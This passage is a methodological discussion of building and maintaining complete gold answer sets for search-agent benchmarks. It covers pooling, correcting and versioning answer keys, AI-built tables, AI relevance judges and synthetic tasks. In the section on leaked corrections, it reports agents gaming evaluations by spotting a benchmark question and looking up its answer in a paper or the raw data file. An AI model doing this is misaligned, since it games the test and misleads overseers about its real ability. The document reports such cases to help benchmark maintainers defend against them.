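Qwen added the most documents. On the DeepSearchQA questions, it found 542 new documents that no other agent found, compared with 194 for Sol, even though it gave the exact gold answer only 39% of the time and Sol did so 90% of the time. Qwen also made about twice as many searches and document requests per question. An agent that searches widely but reasons badly can still be useful in a pool, because the judges will remove its mistakes.

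The phrase filter made the judging manageable but probably left the pool less complete. Each pattern had to match all the documents already accepted for that fact, so a new document that used different wording could easily fail. The filter left 36,909 pairs unjudged. The judges accepted 70% of the pairs that passed, and if even 5% of the unjudged pairs were relevant, the pool missed more than 1,800. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge both this risk and the pool's bias towards the three agents that supplied it.

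### What widens a pool

Adding more systems helps little if they all work the same way. Soboroff notes that runs from one research group are often minor variations on a single system, so it is usually better to take fewer runs from each group and pool more of the top results from each run. Different groups use different search methods, text preparation and queries.

If too few groups contribute results, a collection can depend on just one of them. In 2001, TREC built a collection of Arabic documents using results from only ten groups. For 7 of its 25 topics, more than half of the relevant documents came from a single group. If that group had not taken part, most of the known relevant documents for those topics would have counted as irrelevant without anyone noticing.

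The three CMASS agents used different models but the same search tool, BM25, which ranks documents mainly by the words they share with the query. Adding a fourth model would bring new queries but not a new way of ranking documents. A semantic search tool, which compares meanings, could find relevant documents that share few words with the queries. On the live web, giving agents different sources would add variety, as it does for annotators.

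Manual searching also widens a pool, because people can change their approach after reading what they find. Only 13 of the 129 runs submitted to TREC-8 involved any human help, but Voorhees and colleagues report that such runs supplied most of the relevant documents that only one participant found. The organisers of NTCIR, a Japanese series of retrieval evaluations, supplemented their first pools with their own manual searches, which according to Soboroff found 17% of the unique relevant documents in the first collection.

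Builders can also search for what the pool lacks. Before using the agents' logs, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ran a separate search for each fact that a question depends on. An AI agent wrote four to eight queries per fact, retrieved 100 results per query and merged the rankings. The judges then assessed the top 20 or 40 documents that contained the right names or terms. Together with the evidence from earlier stages and duplicates, this gave 37,280 relevance judgments. The three agents' logs still added 9% more, although none of those agents had been trying to fill gaps.

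Builders with a limited budget also have to choose which candidates to check first. Li and Kanoulas describe methods that make this choice during the judging. After each round, the method estimates which system is performing best, and the judges assess the next unjudged document in that system's ranking. These methods find more relevant documents for the same effort, which suits a gold set because the main aim is to find more items. However, the resulting judgments favour the strongest systems, and the methods can neglect a system like Qwen, whose answers are often wrong but whose searches look in places that the others miss. Builders who use this approach should reserve some judging for the systems that seem to be doing badly.

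## Checking answers outside the gold set and publishing corrected versions

Builders usually close their pool when they publish the benchmark, but later agents may return qualifying items that nobody had found. Builders can treat the gold set as provisional by checking the unlisted items that agents return, adding the correct ones and publishing a new version.

The best argument for checking answers outside the gold set is that strong agents are probably the best available means of finding omissions. They can keep searching after an annotator would have stopped, and developers run them on the benchmark anyway. Any missing item that a tested agent has found will be among its answers outside the gold set, so the builders can check a short list of candidates instead of searching the whole web.

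As agents improve, an unlisted item is also more likely to be right. Let $p$ be an agent's true precision and $c$ the gold coverage. If the agent finds listed and missing items equally easily, the share of its unlisted items that qualify is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

If a gold set contains 90% of the correct items, an agent with a true precision of 60% will be correct on only about 13% of the items it returns that aren't in the set. At a true precision of 98%, about 83% of those unlisted items will be correct. Even if the more precise agent finds correct items missing from the set only a third as often as listed ones, about 64% of its unlisted items will be correct.

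A disagreement with the gold set is a good reason to check it, but not to change it automatically, because the share of disputed answers that turn out to be wrong varies widely. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) took 30 claims on which its fact-checking agent disagreed with an older benchmark. Experts who saw neither verdict sided with the agent on 28. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about Islamic scholarship, used models' answers to pick out 462 suspicious questions, but experts found that only 112 needed correction.

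### From an unlisted item to a decision

The maintainers first collect unlisted items from every system's stored answers, not just from the system of a developer who complains. Grading software may already separate these items, as NVIDIA's does with its "excessive answers". The maintainers then merge duplicates and compare each item with the names already listed. If an agent gives a venue's new name and the gold set has the old one, the gold set only needs the new name as an alias.

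Next, benchmark builders hide which system returned each item, because an adjudicator might otherwise trust an item for coming from the agent at the top of the leaderboard. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues do this when they judge documents from their three agents.

An item needs evidence for every condition in the question. For a Taylor Swift concert, the adjudicator has to confirm that it took place, that the date is right and that it was part of a tour. The agent's citation is a useful starting point, but someone has to check the cited page. In CMASS, a script first confirms that a quotation occurs in the cited document, then an agent reads the passage in context to judge whether it supports the claim.

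If an item outside the gold set qualifies, the maintainers add it. If it fails a condition, they record why. If the evidence is inconclusive, the grader can leave the item out of the precision calculation until someone resolves the question.

If the decision depends on how one reads the question, the question needs rewording, which can be difficult. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected a benchmark of questions about long documents. One question asked for a company's "total debt" without saying what counted. Adding the phrase "all debt plus all lease liabilities" made clear that leases counted, but it also seemed to include $41 million of short-term borrowings that the company had disclosed only in a note. The final wording names the exact lines of the balance sheet.

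Finally, the maintainers rescore every system. Suppose the adjudicators accept Agent A's ten unlisted items in the earlier example, where 50 items qualify and the gold set lists 40. Version 2 of the gold set gives both agents their true scores. Agent A's F1 rises from 0.889 to 1.000. Agent B's answer hasn't changed, but its recall falls from 95% to 76% and its F1 from 0.974 to 0.864. If the maintainers rescored only Agent A, the leaderboard would show 1.000 next to 0.974, and a lead of almost 14 points would look like less than three. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) applies the same principle to document search by judging whatever each new system adds.

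### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues tested a similar procedure, Audit-then-Score, on factual claims instead of lists. Their benchmark consists of sentences from AI-written research reports. A fact-checking agent has to decide whether the wider literature supports each sentence, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled.

Experts first label the claims. A new agent, the challenger, then labels them too and submits its verdict with evidence wherever it disagrees with the benchmark. An auditor compares the submission with the existing explanation and accepts the change if the challenger's evidence is better. The maintainers update the benchmark and only then score the challenger.

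To measure whether this improved the labels, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check reports on topics in which they had published. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences to which the researchers had added an error, and the rest were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

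They labelled the claims alone at first, then audited three successively stronger agents:

| Round | Expert accuracy on hidden tests | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The experts' score of 60.8% mainly shows that they overlooked many planted errors, even in their own fields. It doesn't mean they would mislabel four in ten ordinary claims, because 120 of the 143 hidden tests contained a planted error. Someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have been right 84% of the time.

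Experts working alone got 56 hidden tests wrong. The first agent had the right answer on 40 of these, and the experts corrected 32 of those 40 after seeing its evidence. On the other 16, the agent was also wrong, and the experts corrected none. No comparison group reread the claims without an agent's help, but if rereading alone had been enough, the experts would probably have fixed some of those 16. The agent's evidence therefore seems to have led to the corrections.

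Each audit round also took less expert time than the one before because there were fewer disagreements, and the three rounds together took about half as much as the original labelling. Huang and colleagues used the recorded decisions to simulate auditing only some of the disagreements. Checking a random 75% in each round would have given a final accuracy of 89.5%, while checking 25% would have given 76.2%.

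These results suggest that adjudicators of a list can also do better by assessing evidence that agents present than by searching alone. The hidden tests would work for lists too. Maintainers could remove a few confirmed concerts from the adjudicators' copy of the list, mix them in with the agents' unlisted items and see whether the adjudicators put them back.

The main difference is that every claim in Huang and colleagues' benchmark already has a label, which each new agent can dispute. Nobody can dispute a concert's absence from the gold set until an agent or a person finds the concert, so the jump from 60.8% to 90.9% doesn't indicate how much gold coverage would rise.

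### Releases and change logs

Once maintainers change a gold set, a score is hard to interpret without a version number. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues publish a dated release history and ask researchers to name the version they used. Their first release, on August 20, 2026, had 57 questions from one source benchmark. The October 25 release had 423 questions from four, so average scores on the two releases can't be compared.

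A change log should explain each correction well enough for a reader to dispute it. Zhang changed 106 of the benchmark's 1,082 entries, 16 of them because the answer left out members of a list or an equally correct form. For each change, the log has the original entry, the new one and a note. Most notes quote the relevant page or show the arithmetic, but 13 from the first round of review don't give a reason for the change. The release also includes the original file for comparison.

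The number of changes in a corrected benchmark can overstate how many answers were wrong. BIRD is a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and its maintainers published a corrected development set in November 2025. *SALUS* (2026) compares it with an earlier version and finds 475 tasks with a different gold query. Only 109 of them had the same question but a different query result, and a manual check confirmed that the old answer was wrong in all 109. The other changes may have been useful, but they don't show that the old answer to the same question was wrong. Maintainers could save researchers this comparison by marking which changes affect the score.

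DeepSearchQA has no comparable record in its repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. Gupta and colleagues uploaded the answer file once and hadn't replaced it by July 2026. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues later changed the answers to six of the 71 questions they adapted, partly to suit their own document collection. Those changes are in CMASS, so a developer who downloads the original file still gets the old answers.

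### Comparing old and new scores

After a gold set is corrected, older scores are no longer comparable with newer ones. If maintainers have kept each agent's full answers, they can fix this by rerunning the grader, without new searches. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which agents modify a database. The researchers replayed the stored actions from 4,320 runs on a clean database and compared the results with the reference. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the order of the agents changed, which showed that the old scores had ranked the agents incorrectly even though they were comparable with one another.

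Researchers who published only averages can't rescore their results, so maintainers should also keep old versions available. A team with an older result can then test its new agent on the same version. Huang and colleagues accept either rescoring or testing on the old version, provided that everyone specifies the version used.

Rescoring is fair only if an added item already qualified when the agent ran. A count of Margaret Atwood's Booker shortlistings from early 2019 shouldn't become wrong because of *The Testaments*, which was shortlisted later that year. The change log therefore needs to distinguish corrections, which apply to earlier runs, from updates, which apply only to later ones.

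Changing one thing at a time also helps. Zhang corrected the answers and switched from a grader that compared text strings to a language model that compares meanings. Both changes may be improvements, but either could explain a higher score on the new version. Scoring the same outputs with the old grader and the new answers would separate the two effects.

### Omissions that every system shares

Checking unlisted items can't reveal a qualifying item that no agent returned. Suppose 55 items qualify in the example instead of 50, and neither agent found the other five. Agent A still has an F1 of 1.000 on version 2, although its true F1 is 0.952. The corrected list may also look more trustworthy than it is, because adjudicators have confirmed every item on it.

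Zhang acknowledges that the corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently but been marked wrong on, so they don't provide an error rate for the whole benchmark. They may also favour that system over others whose disputed answers nobody checked. Questions that ask for counts or lists were the least thoroughly audited. On about 95 of them, a capable system disagreed with the reference answer, but Zhang couldn't prove the reference wrong and left it unchanged.

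One remedy is to audit every answer, including those nobody has disputed. For *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand people from long conversations, a model that hadn't helped build the benchmark examined all 1,533 entries. People then checked the objections it raised against the source conversations, removed an unsupported part from 129 reference answers, and withdrew 67 entries. A similar audit of a list would catch wrong items, but not missing ones unless the auditor also searched for new candidates.

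Using different agents over time helps more with omissions. After the first audit in Huang and colleagues' experiment, 28 hidden tests still had the wrong label. By the third audit, stronger agents had helped the experts reduce that number to 13. Some shared omissions are therefore only temporary, but when the latest agent finds nothing new, maintainers still can't tell how many remain.

### Developers who argue for their own answers

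Developers have a reason to argue that unlisted items their agent found belong in the gold set, but little reason to report a missing item that their agent also missed. An agent can also make a persuasive case for a wrong answer. On 23 hidden tests in the first audit, the expert was initially right and the agent was wrong. The experts kept the right answer on 19 of these and gave it up on four.

The procedure above reduces this advantage, because the maintainers collect items from every system and adjudicators don't know whose item they are judging. If there are too many items to check, the maintainers should take a random sample from all the systems instead of checking everything from the developers who ask first.

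The benefit of requiring a second approval is less clear. Huang and colleagues tried accepting a change only if both the expert and a separate AI auditor agreed. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in the second audit but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, because the rule blocked some good corrections along with bad ones. They also worry that repeated changes could gradually fit the benchmark to the tendencies of the agents that propose them. Their maintenance plan calls for experts to recheck the benchmark once accumulated changes affect more than 5% of its verdicts.

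### Corrections that leak answers

A public change log can put the question, the right answer and the evidence on one page, where a search agent may find them. *Glasseek* (2026) documents an agent that suspected a question came from a benchmark, opened a research paper and found the answer, "Copper", in one of its examples. Another agent looked for a benchmark's raw data file to find the matching question.

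Publishing corrections adds little to this risk if the full answer file is already public, as it is for DeepSearchQA. Other builders restrict access. Jeong releases the Ko-WideSearch data only on request, because agents answer its questions on the live web. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues publish their answers but withhold the reasoning steps behind them. They offer to score other researchers' runs against those steps.

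Maintainers of a live-web benchmark could publish the number and type of corrections and give the details only to people who ask. The drawback is that fewer people would check the maintainers' decisions, whereas any reader can challenge a correction in a public log like Zhang's. If agents can search only a fixed collection of documents, the maintainers can publish the full log without the agents finding it during a test, although developers might still include it in a later model's training data.

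## Using AI agents to build and check the gold set

In the methods described so far, AI agents mostly propose candidates or dispute answers, and people decide what goes on the list. Builders can instead have one agent compile the list and others look for errors and omissions, while people check a sample.

Using agents to build and check a gold set is cheap. When Jeong tested agents on Ko-WideSearch, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.87 per table and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about $0.23. At the higher price, ten independent searches for each of the 228 tables would cost about $2,000. On WideSearch, a person needed an average of 2.33 hours per question. Agents can also read sources in many languages, their software can log every query and page, and builders can rerun them whenever the answers may have changed.

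Builders can also have agents check one another's work. One agent looks for concerts missing from another's list, a third tries to refute each proposed addition, and the process repeats until the budget runs out. Few people would repeat a search five times to add one more concert to a list of 533. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues already use auditing agents for CMASS. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes AI audits of a benchmark that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed several times. The audits found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. The defects were in tasks rather than missing list members, but they show that agents can catch mistakes that careful reviewers overlook.

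Longer searches do not always produce better results. In Jeong's tests, Qwen3.6-35B made 947 tool calls on one question and produced no table. GPT-5.5 averaged 33 calls per table and completed the most rows correctly.

### How Ko-WideSearch builds its tables

Jeong used GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-flash to build and check the gold tables, in five steps:

1. **Building.** An agent receives a starting point, such as a TV season, a league or an election. It writes a question about a closed set that has an authoritative complete list, usually with 8 to 40 members, and fills in the table by searching the live web in Korean. Values that change get an "as of" date.
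2. **Closed-book test.** A model without web access tries to reproduce the table from memory. The pipeline rejects the table if the model recovers at least half of the cells or if the result is inconclusive.
3. **Re-enumeration.** An agent from a different model family receives only the question and lists the members again. The table passes if the two lists have an F1 of at least 0.7.
4. **Attribute check.** An agent looks up each member's details again. The pipeline drops any column where fewer than 60% of the values agree, and at least one column of details has to survive.
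5. **Human spot-check.** A native speaker reviews a sample from all three difficulty levels for complete membership, clear boundaries, accurate cells and answers that stay stable over time.

If a set has more than 100 members, the build agent divides it into smaller ranges, lists the members of each range separately and merges the results. The pipeline also makes a second list of the ranges to catch any that the build agent left out. The released tables have only 8 to 46 rows, so they don't show how well this works.

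Only the re-enumeration and the spot-check test whether members are missing. The closed-book test measures what a model remembers, and the attribute check starts from the members already listed. Jeong doesn't report how many tables the native speaker spot-checked or what the review found, so the published evidence for completeness comes mainly from the re-enumeration.

### What an F1 of 0.7 allows

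Suppose 26 items qualify, the gold set lists 14 of them and the second agent finds all 26. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 14}{14 + 26} = 0.70$$

The table passes, although it lacks nearly half of its members.

If the second agent's list is complete and every gold item is correct, the F1 between the two lists is the same as a perfect agent's, $2c/(1+c)$, where $c$ is again gold coverage. A threshold of $t$ therefore accepts coverage as low as

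$$c = \frac{t}{2-t}$$

A threshold of 0.7 would let through a list with only 54% of its members, and a threshold of 0.9 would let through one with 82%. The threshold would have to be about 0.974 to rule out coverage below 95%. For Jeong's table of 17 provinces in two elections, a list that omitted one whole election would fail at the 0.7 threshold (F1 of 0.67), but a list with 19 of the 34 rows would pass (0.72).

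These are worst cases. Jeong doesn't publish the agreement scores, and many accepted tables may have scored close to 1, since the builder had to choose sets with an authoritative list. A very strict threshold would have rejected good tables, because the second agent also makes mistakes. GPT-5.4 averaged an Item-F1 of only 89.0 on the finished benchmark.

The larger problem is that the pipeline doesn't repair the differences it finds. If a 14-row table passes the check against a 26-row list, the 14 rows become the gold set, and an agent that later returns all 26 items gets a precision of 54%. Jeong describes no step that checks the other 12 items or adds the correct ones. When the attribute check drops a column, the pipeline rewrites the question to match, but when the table and the list disagree about members, it only accepts or rejects the table.

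Checking the differences would not take long. The tables average about 19 rows. If the two lists typically had an F1 of 0.9 and were equally long, each would contain about two rows missing from the other, for a total of fewer than 900 rows across the benchmark. With the evidence already collected, a person who spent three minutes on each row could check them all in about 45 hours.

Even this would miss any item that neither agent found, since two lists with the same gaps have an F1 of 1.

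### Three forms of circularity

Jeong uses a different model family for the re-enumeration so that no model checks its own list. This reduces one kind of circularity, but other kinds remain and bias the results in different directions.

A benchmark may grade the same model that built its gold set. Given the same question, that model will tend to repeat its earlier searches and miss the same items, so its measured recall is too high. This favours that model, and probably closely related models, over agents that search elsewhere.

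Ko-WideSearch grades GPT-5.4, three other GPT models and two DeepSeek models. The results don't suggest that these models have a large advantage in finding members, since Claude-Opus-4.7 has the highest Item-F1, 94.6, compared with 92.8 for GPT-5.5. However, Claude's lead might be larger on a more complete list.

Different models can share blind spots because they learn from similar text and use the same search tools. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* that models trained on very similar web text may make highly correlated judgments. Agreement between models is then weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, as is agreement between people who use the same search engine. Shared blind spots tend to inflate the recall of all AI agents that have them, without favouring the builder's company. An agent that finds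 extra correct answers in an archive the others can't search loses precision, because answers missing from the gold set are marked wrong.

*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* offers some evidence that different models make similar judgments. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately judged 18,870 query-document pairs from TREC-COVID. The rankings of 11 search systems based on their judgments had a correlation of 0.89, while GPT-4.1's ranking had a correlation of only 0.69 with the ranking based on human judgments. Shared errors would explain this pattern, but so would stricter criteria or mistakes by the human specialists.

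The third form of circularity arises when a model judges answers and gives higher ratings to those that resemble its own. If it decides which candidates enter the gold set, it may accept wrong items that models rate as plausible and reject correct ones that they rate as unlikely. Systems similar to the judge then score too high and dissimilar ones too low, even if a person compiled the original candidates. Jeong avoids this problem in Ko-WideSearch's main scores by comparing cells with fixed rules instead of a judge model.

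### The dispute over AI relevance judgments

Most of the evidence about AI judges comes from document search, where researchers have compared them with TREC's human assessors. They usually report two measures. Cohen's kappa compares individual judgments, and Kendall's tau compares the rankings of systems that the judgments produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad \tau = 1 - 2s$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of judgments on which the two judges agree, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $s$ is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, assuming no ties. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement.

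Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeat 10,828 human relevance judgments from a 2021 TREC track. It agreed with the assessors on 70% of the passages, but chance would have produced 59% agreement, so kappa was only 0.26. An earlier comparison of two sets of human judgments found a kappa of 0.52. GPT-3.5 accepted only 42% of the passages that the assessors considered relevant, and the assessors had rejected almost half of the passages it accepted. Even so, the same system ranked first under GPT-3.5's judgments and the assessors'.

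Later models did better. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o with a judging tool called UMBRELA on 77 runs from TREC 2024. On the 27 topics that people had judged independently, the human and AI rankings had a tau of 0.89 on the main measure. Results did not clearly improve when people edited the AI's labels or when the AI first filtered out irrelevant passages. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that AI judgments could replace human ones for measuring a run's overall effectiveness.

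This is the best evidence for AI judges, but it is weaker evidence for gold sets. When Upadhyay and colleagues compared the rankings one topic at a time, the average tau was only 0.55. Errors on different topics partly cancel out in a system's average score, but that doesn't correct the errors in an individual gold set. GPT-4o was also more lenient than the assessors, marking about 110 passages per topic as containing at least part of an answer, while they marked about 84.

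Some of the disagreements came from human errors. For a question about cancer rates on "the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. GPT-4o rejected the passage, and Upadhyay and colleagues thought the model was right.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the same TREC results. They argue that the high overall tau comes partly from weak systems, which any judge can tell apart from strong ones. Among the best systems, agreement was much lower. They also simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results before UMBRELA judged them:

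| Systems compared | Tau, original results | Tau, after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The reordering raised the systems' scores from human judges, but by far less than it raised their scores from UMBRELA. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the AI judge but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judges. Clarke's team had also submitted a real run designed to exploit AI judging. It pooled results from 15 preliminary runs and ordered them mainly by GPT-4o's judgments. The run came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors. With only 27 human-judged topics, some differences among the top systems may be noise, but noise probably doesn't explain a gap of 23 places.

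In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested whether AI judges favour AI-based search systems. They made an artificial ranking by sorting the retrieved passages by their human labels. On questions from 2019, this ranking scored 0.89 under human judgments, while the best AI-based system scored 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the artificial ranking scored 0.86 and every AI-based system scored higher, up to 0.95.

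The experiment probably overstates the bias. The artificial ranking follows particular assessors' labels, including their mistakes, so a different human judge would also have marked it down. Balog and colleagues did not include a second set of human judgments, which would have shown by how much. They also found no sign that the AI judge was biased toward AI-written text. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro graded them slightly lower, if anything.

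Soboroff (2024) makes a more general objection in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. The answer key limits the performance a benchmark can measure, because a system that matches the key gets a perfect score and a better system loses marks wherever it differs. If an AI model writes the key, a newer model will seem worse wherever it improves on that model. Soboroff acknowledges that human judgments also impose a limit, but considers human performance a more suitable standard. He would accept a judge model that has information the tested systems lack, or one that looks for assessors' mistakes.

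The ceiling applies to an AI-built gold set that never changes. It matters less if maintainers check answers missing from the key and add the correct ones, because a better agent can then improve the key. Clarke and Dietz claim that only people can provide a true gold standard, because relevance depends on what is useful to a person. This is less persuasive for lists of facts, such as whether Taylor Swift played Brisbane on a given date, which good evidence can establish whether a person or an agent finds it. A person should still decide what a vague condition means, such as which airlines count as low-cost.

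### Dividing the judging between people and AI

By 2026, researchers were studying how to combine human and model judges. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) have people judge the top three documents from each system. A model then judges the rest of each system's top ten, using some of the human judgments as examples.

On the 2019 TREC questions, the model's labels had an F1 of 0.76 against the human labels when the model was given no examples, and 0.88 when it was given three relevant examples. Otero and Parapar also measured how well the judgments preserved conclusions about which systems differed significantly, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The human judgments of the top three documents alone scored 0.73, and adding the model's judgments raised the score to 0.92.

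Adding AI judgments doesn't always help. On TREC-8, which has much longer documents, human judgments alone scored 0.83, but adding judgments from a model that learned from examples lowered the score to 0.73 at best. Otero and Parapar report that having another model first summarise what counts as relevant worked substantially better than examples on these documents. The judging model had only 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. Builders should still test whether AI judgments improve their own gold sets before relying on them.

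A similar division of work would suit lists. People could write the inclusion rule and decide a few difficult cases, including some near misses, and agents could apply those decisions to the remaining candidates. TREC has kept human judges. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), the organisers evaluated search results with both human and automated judgments, although the human assessors had time for only three runs from each group.

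### Which safeguards work

Using separate model families makes it less likely that an agent will approve its own omissions. But agents from different families can still miss the same items if they search the same sources, and in Ko-WideSearch both families searched the Korean web with the same kind of tools. As with human searchers, giving the second agent different sources would probably help more. Builders should also use the second agent's list to find missing items, not just to accept or reject the first list.

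Evidence that a person can check is a better safeguard against wrong items, so each item should come with a link and a short quotation for every condition. Ko-WideSearch publishes one source link per table, which is convenient if that page lists every member but less useful for details from other pages. To check for missing items, a person could compare each table with the authoritative list that Jeong requires for its set. This would be much stronger evidence of completeness than an F1 of 0.7 between two agents.

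A human-only control sample tests for blind spots that agents share. The builders choose some questions at random, and people compile the answer lists for them without using AI tools or seeing the agents' answers. People who see the agents' answers may follow them. In Upadhyay and colleagues' study, the average per-topic tau between human and AI judgments was 0.55 when the assessors worked independently and 0.72 when they saw the AI's labels. The two conditions used different topics, so seeing the labels may not explain the whole increase.

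At WideSearch's average of 2.33 hours per question, a person could compile 30 control lists in about 70 hours. If these lists revealed no missing members, builders could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of the tables lacked a member that such a search would find. People can miss the same items as agents, so the result wouldn't prove that the tables were complete, but it would be much more informative than an unreported spot-check.

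Reporting results with and without the builder's model family is easy but limited. If Jeong removed the GPT and DeepSeek models from the leaderboard, Claude-Opus-4.8 would lead on complete rows with 52.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.7%, but Jeong considers only gaps above about five points robust. Removing models also doesn't add answers missing from the gold set.

Builders can measure the advantage a model family gets from building the tables more directly by having two families each build half of them. Suppose GPT beats Claude by three points on the GPT-built tables and loses by one point on the Claude-built ones. If the two halves are otherwise comparable, the four-point swing suggests that building the tables helped one or both families. Merging both families' lists and checking every disputed item should then reduce the swing. If it doesn't, members that only one family found are probably not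 the cause. The swing may instead come from the topics each family chose or how it worded the questions.

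## Designing tasks whose complete answer is known by construction

In every method so far, builders start with a question about the world and then look for its answer. If they instead create the items themselves, or compute the answer from data they control, they know the complete gold set before any agent sees the question. Suppose a program writes 1,000 invented concert records and gives 37 of them the city Lisbon. The gold set for "every Lisbon concert" is those 37 records, and no archive can contain another because the concerts exist only in the program's file.

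The best argument for constructing tasks from a known answer set is that completeness no longer depends on how well anyone searched, so the gold set can't be incomplete because annotators and agents missed the same items. Each new question also costs almost nothing to make, and builders can make a list ten times longer while keeping everything else the same.

Benchmark builders can also ask questions whose correct answer is the empty set. *Trace as State* (2026) tests models on GraphWalks, a benchmark of questions about networks of linked nodes. One type of question asks for every node that links directly to a given node, and for 13 of the 100 questions of this type, there are none. A program can confirm this by checking every link, whereas a failed web search would leave some doubt.

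### Items planted in long text

The simplest design is to hide a few known items in a long text that contains no others. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended an older test of this kind, needle in a haystack, in which a model has to retrieve one sentence (the needle) inserted into a long, irrelevant text.

In one version, one sentence gives 12345 as a "special magic number" for the term "long-context", and a sentence elsewhere gives 54321. The model has to return every magic number for that term, so the gold set is {12345, 54321}. Another version scatters the statements X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the text and asks for every variable with the value 12345, so the model has to follow the chain to find all three.

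Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on texts of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Almost all the models found a single needle nearly every time, but most did much worse on the harder tasks as the text grew. Yi-34B often returned incomplete answers. The grading program checked only whether the expected answers appeared in the output, so adding wrong answers did not lower a model's score. Because the gold set was complete, the program could also have counted every unlisted item as a mistake.

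The builder can guarantee a complete list of the items they inserted, but the filler text may contain other correct answers. As filler, Hsieh and colleagues used either a few repeated sentences, such as "The grass is green", or essays by the investor Paul Graham. Neither is likely to mention a magic number for "long-context". But if the question asked for everyone who had lived in Paris, an essay might easily mention someone the builder had overlooked.

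Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, used a language model and manual review to remove unintended answers from their filler. This requires searching for missing items again, but the text is finite, so a reviewer can read all of it. Sileo (2025), in *Logic Haystacks*, avoids the search by generating the filler too. Each sentence of simplified English has a matching logical formula, so Sileo can prove that the distracting sentences don't affect the answer, but the text doesn't resemble anything people write.

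Planted items can also be too easy to spot. Modarressi and colleagues point out that in many needle tests, models can find the answer by matching words in the question to words in the text. A simple text search for "special magic number" would find every item in the first example. Items in real lists rarely share a phrase like that. For example, one newspaper may call a Taylor Swift concert a show, and another may mention only the stadium.

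### Answers computed from records

In the second design, a program assembles many records and calculates the answer from them. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for half of its benchmark, with records taken from existing sets of short texts that people had labelled.

Suppose the records are five text messages labeled spam, not spam, spam, spam and not spam, and the first three come from user 17. The model sees the messages, dates and user numbers but not the labels. If the question is how many of user 17's messages are spam, the program counts the hidden spam labels on that user's messages and gets two. Bertsch and colleagues generate inputs of up to 4 million tokens, with questions about totals, individual users and changes over time.

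The arithmetic is exact, but the labels it uses may be wrong. If each label independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a set of 200 messages has a 37% chance of having no errors ($0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$). Each set is used for 25 questions, so one wrong label can affect many answers.

To reduce the number of wrong labels, Bertsch and colleagues had two models label every example and removed those where both disagreed with the dataset's label, which was at most 0.635% of any dataset. Many of these were clearly mislabelled, and the others were mostly just difficult. A wrong label remains after this check if either model makes the same mistake.

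A further experiment suggests that wrong labels explain few of the failures. Bertsch and colleagues gave four models text that included the gold labels, so that labelling mistakes by the models or in the dataset could not affect the result. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. Most models scored below 50% on the benchmark at 128,000 tokens, so the main difficulty was finding and counting the right records.

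Generated facts can also be ambiguous. If a record has Ana moving from Lisbon to Porto in May, it is unclear whether a list of people who lived in Porto that month should include her. The program applies the rule its developer chose, but the model may not be given that rule. One RULER task is to find the three most frequent words in a text, and it has more than one correct answer if the third and fourth words are tied. A person who writes questions one at a time may notice such a case, but a generator can repeat it in thousands of questions.

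Networks are less prone to this problem, because a link either exists or doesn't. *GraphNIAH* (2026) uses real-world networks and includes questions about how many nodes can be reached from a starting point, which a program can answer by following the links. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on these questions 85% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 73%, though Sol answered fewer of them.

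Builders can also generate whole websites. For *BaRA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 50 small sites on different topics, with text from a Gemini model and real images and videos. They can reconstruct each site's pages and media from its files, so they know exactly what an agent should collect.

### Labelling every passage in a small collection

The third design uses real documents but so few of them that the builders can check everything. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, started with a small set of research papers and divided them into passages. The answer to a question $q$ about the collection $C$ is the union of the answers in its passages:

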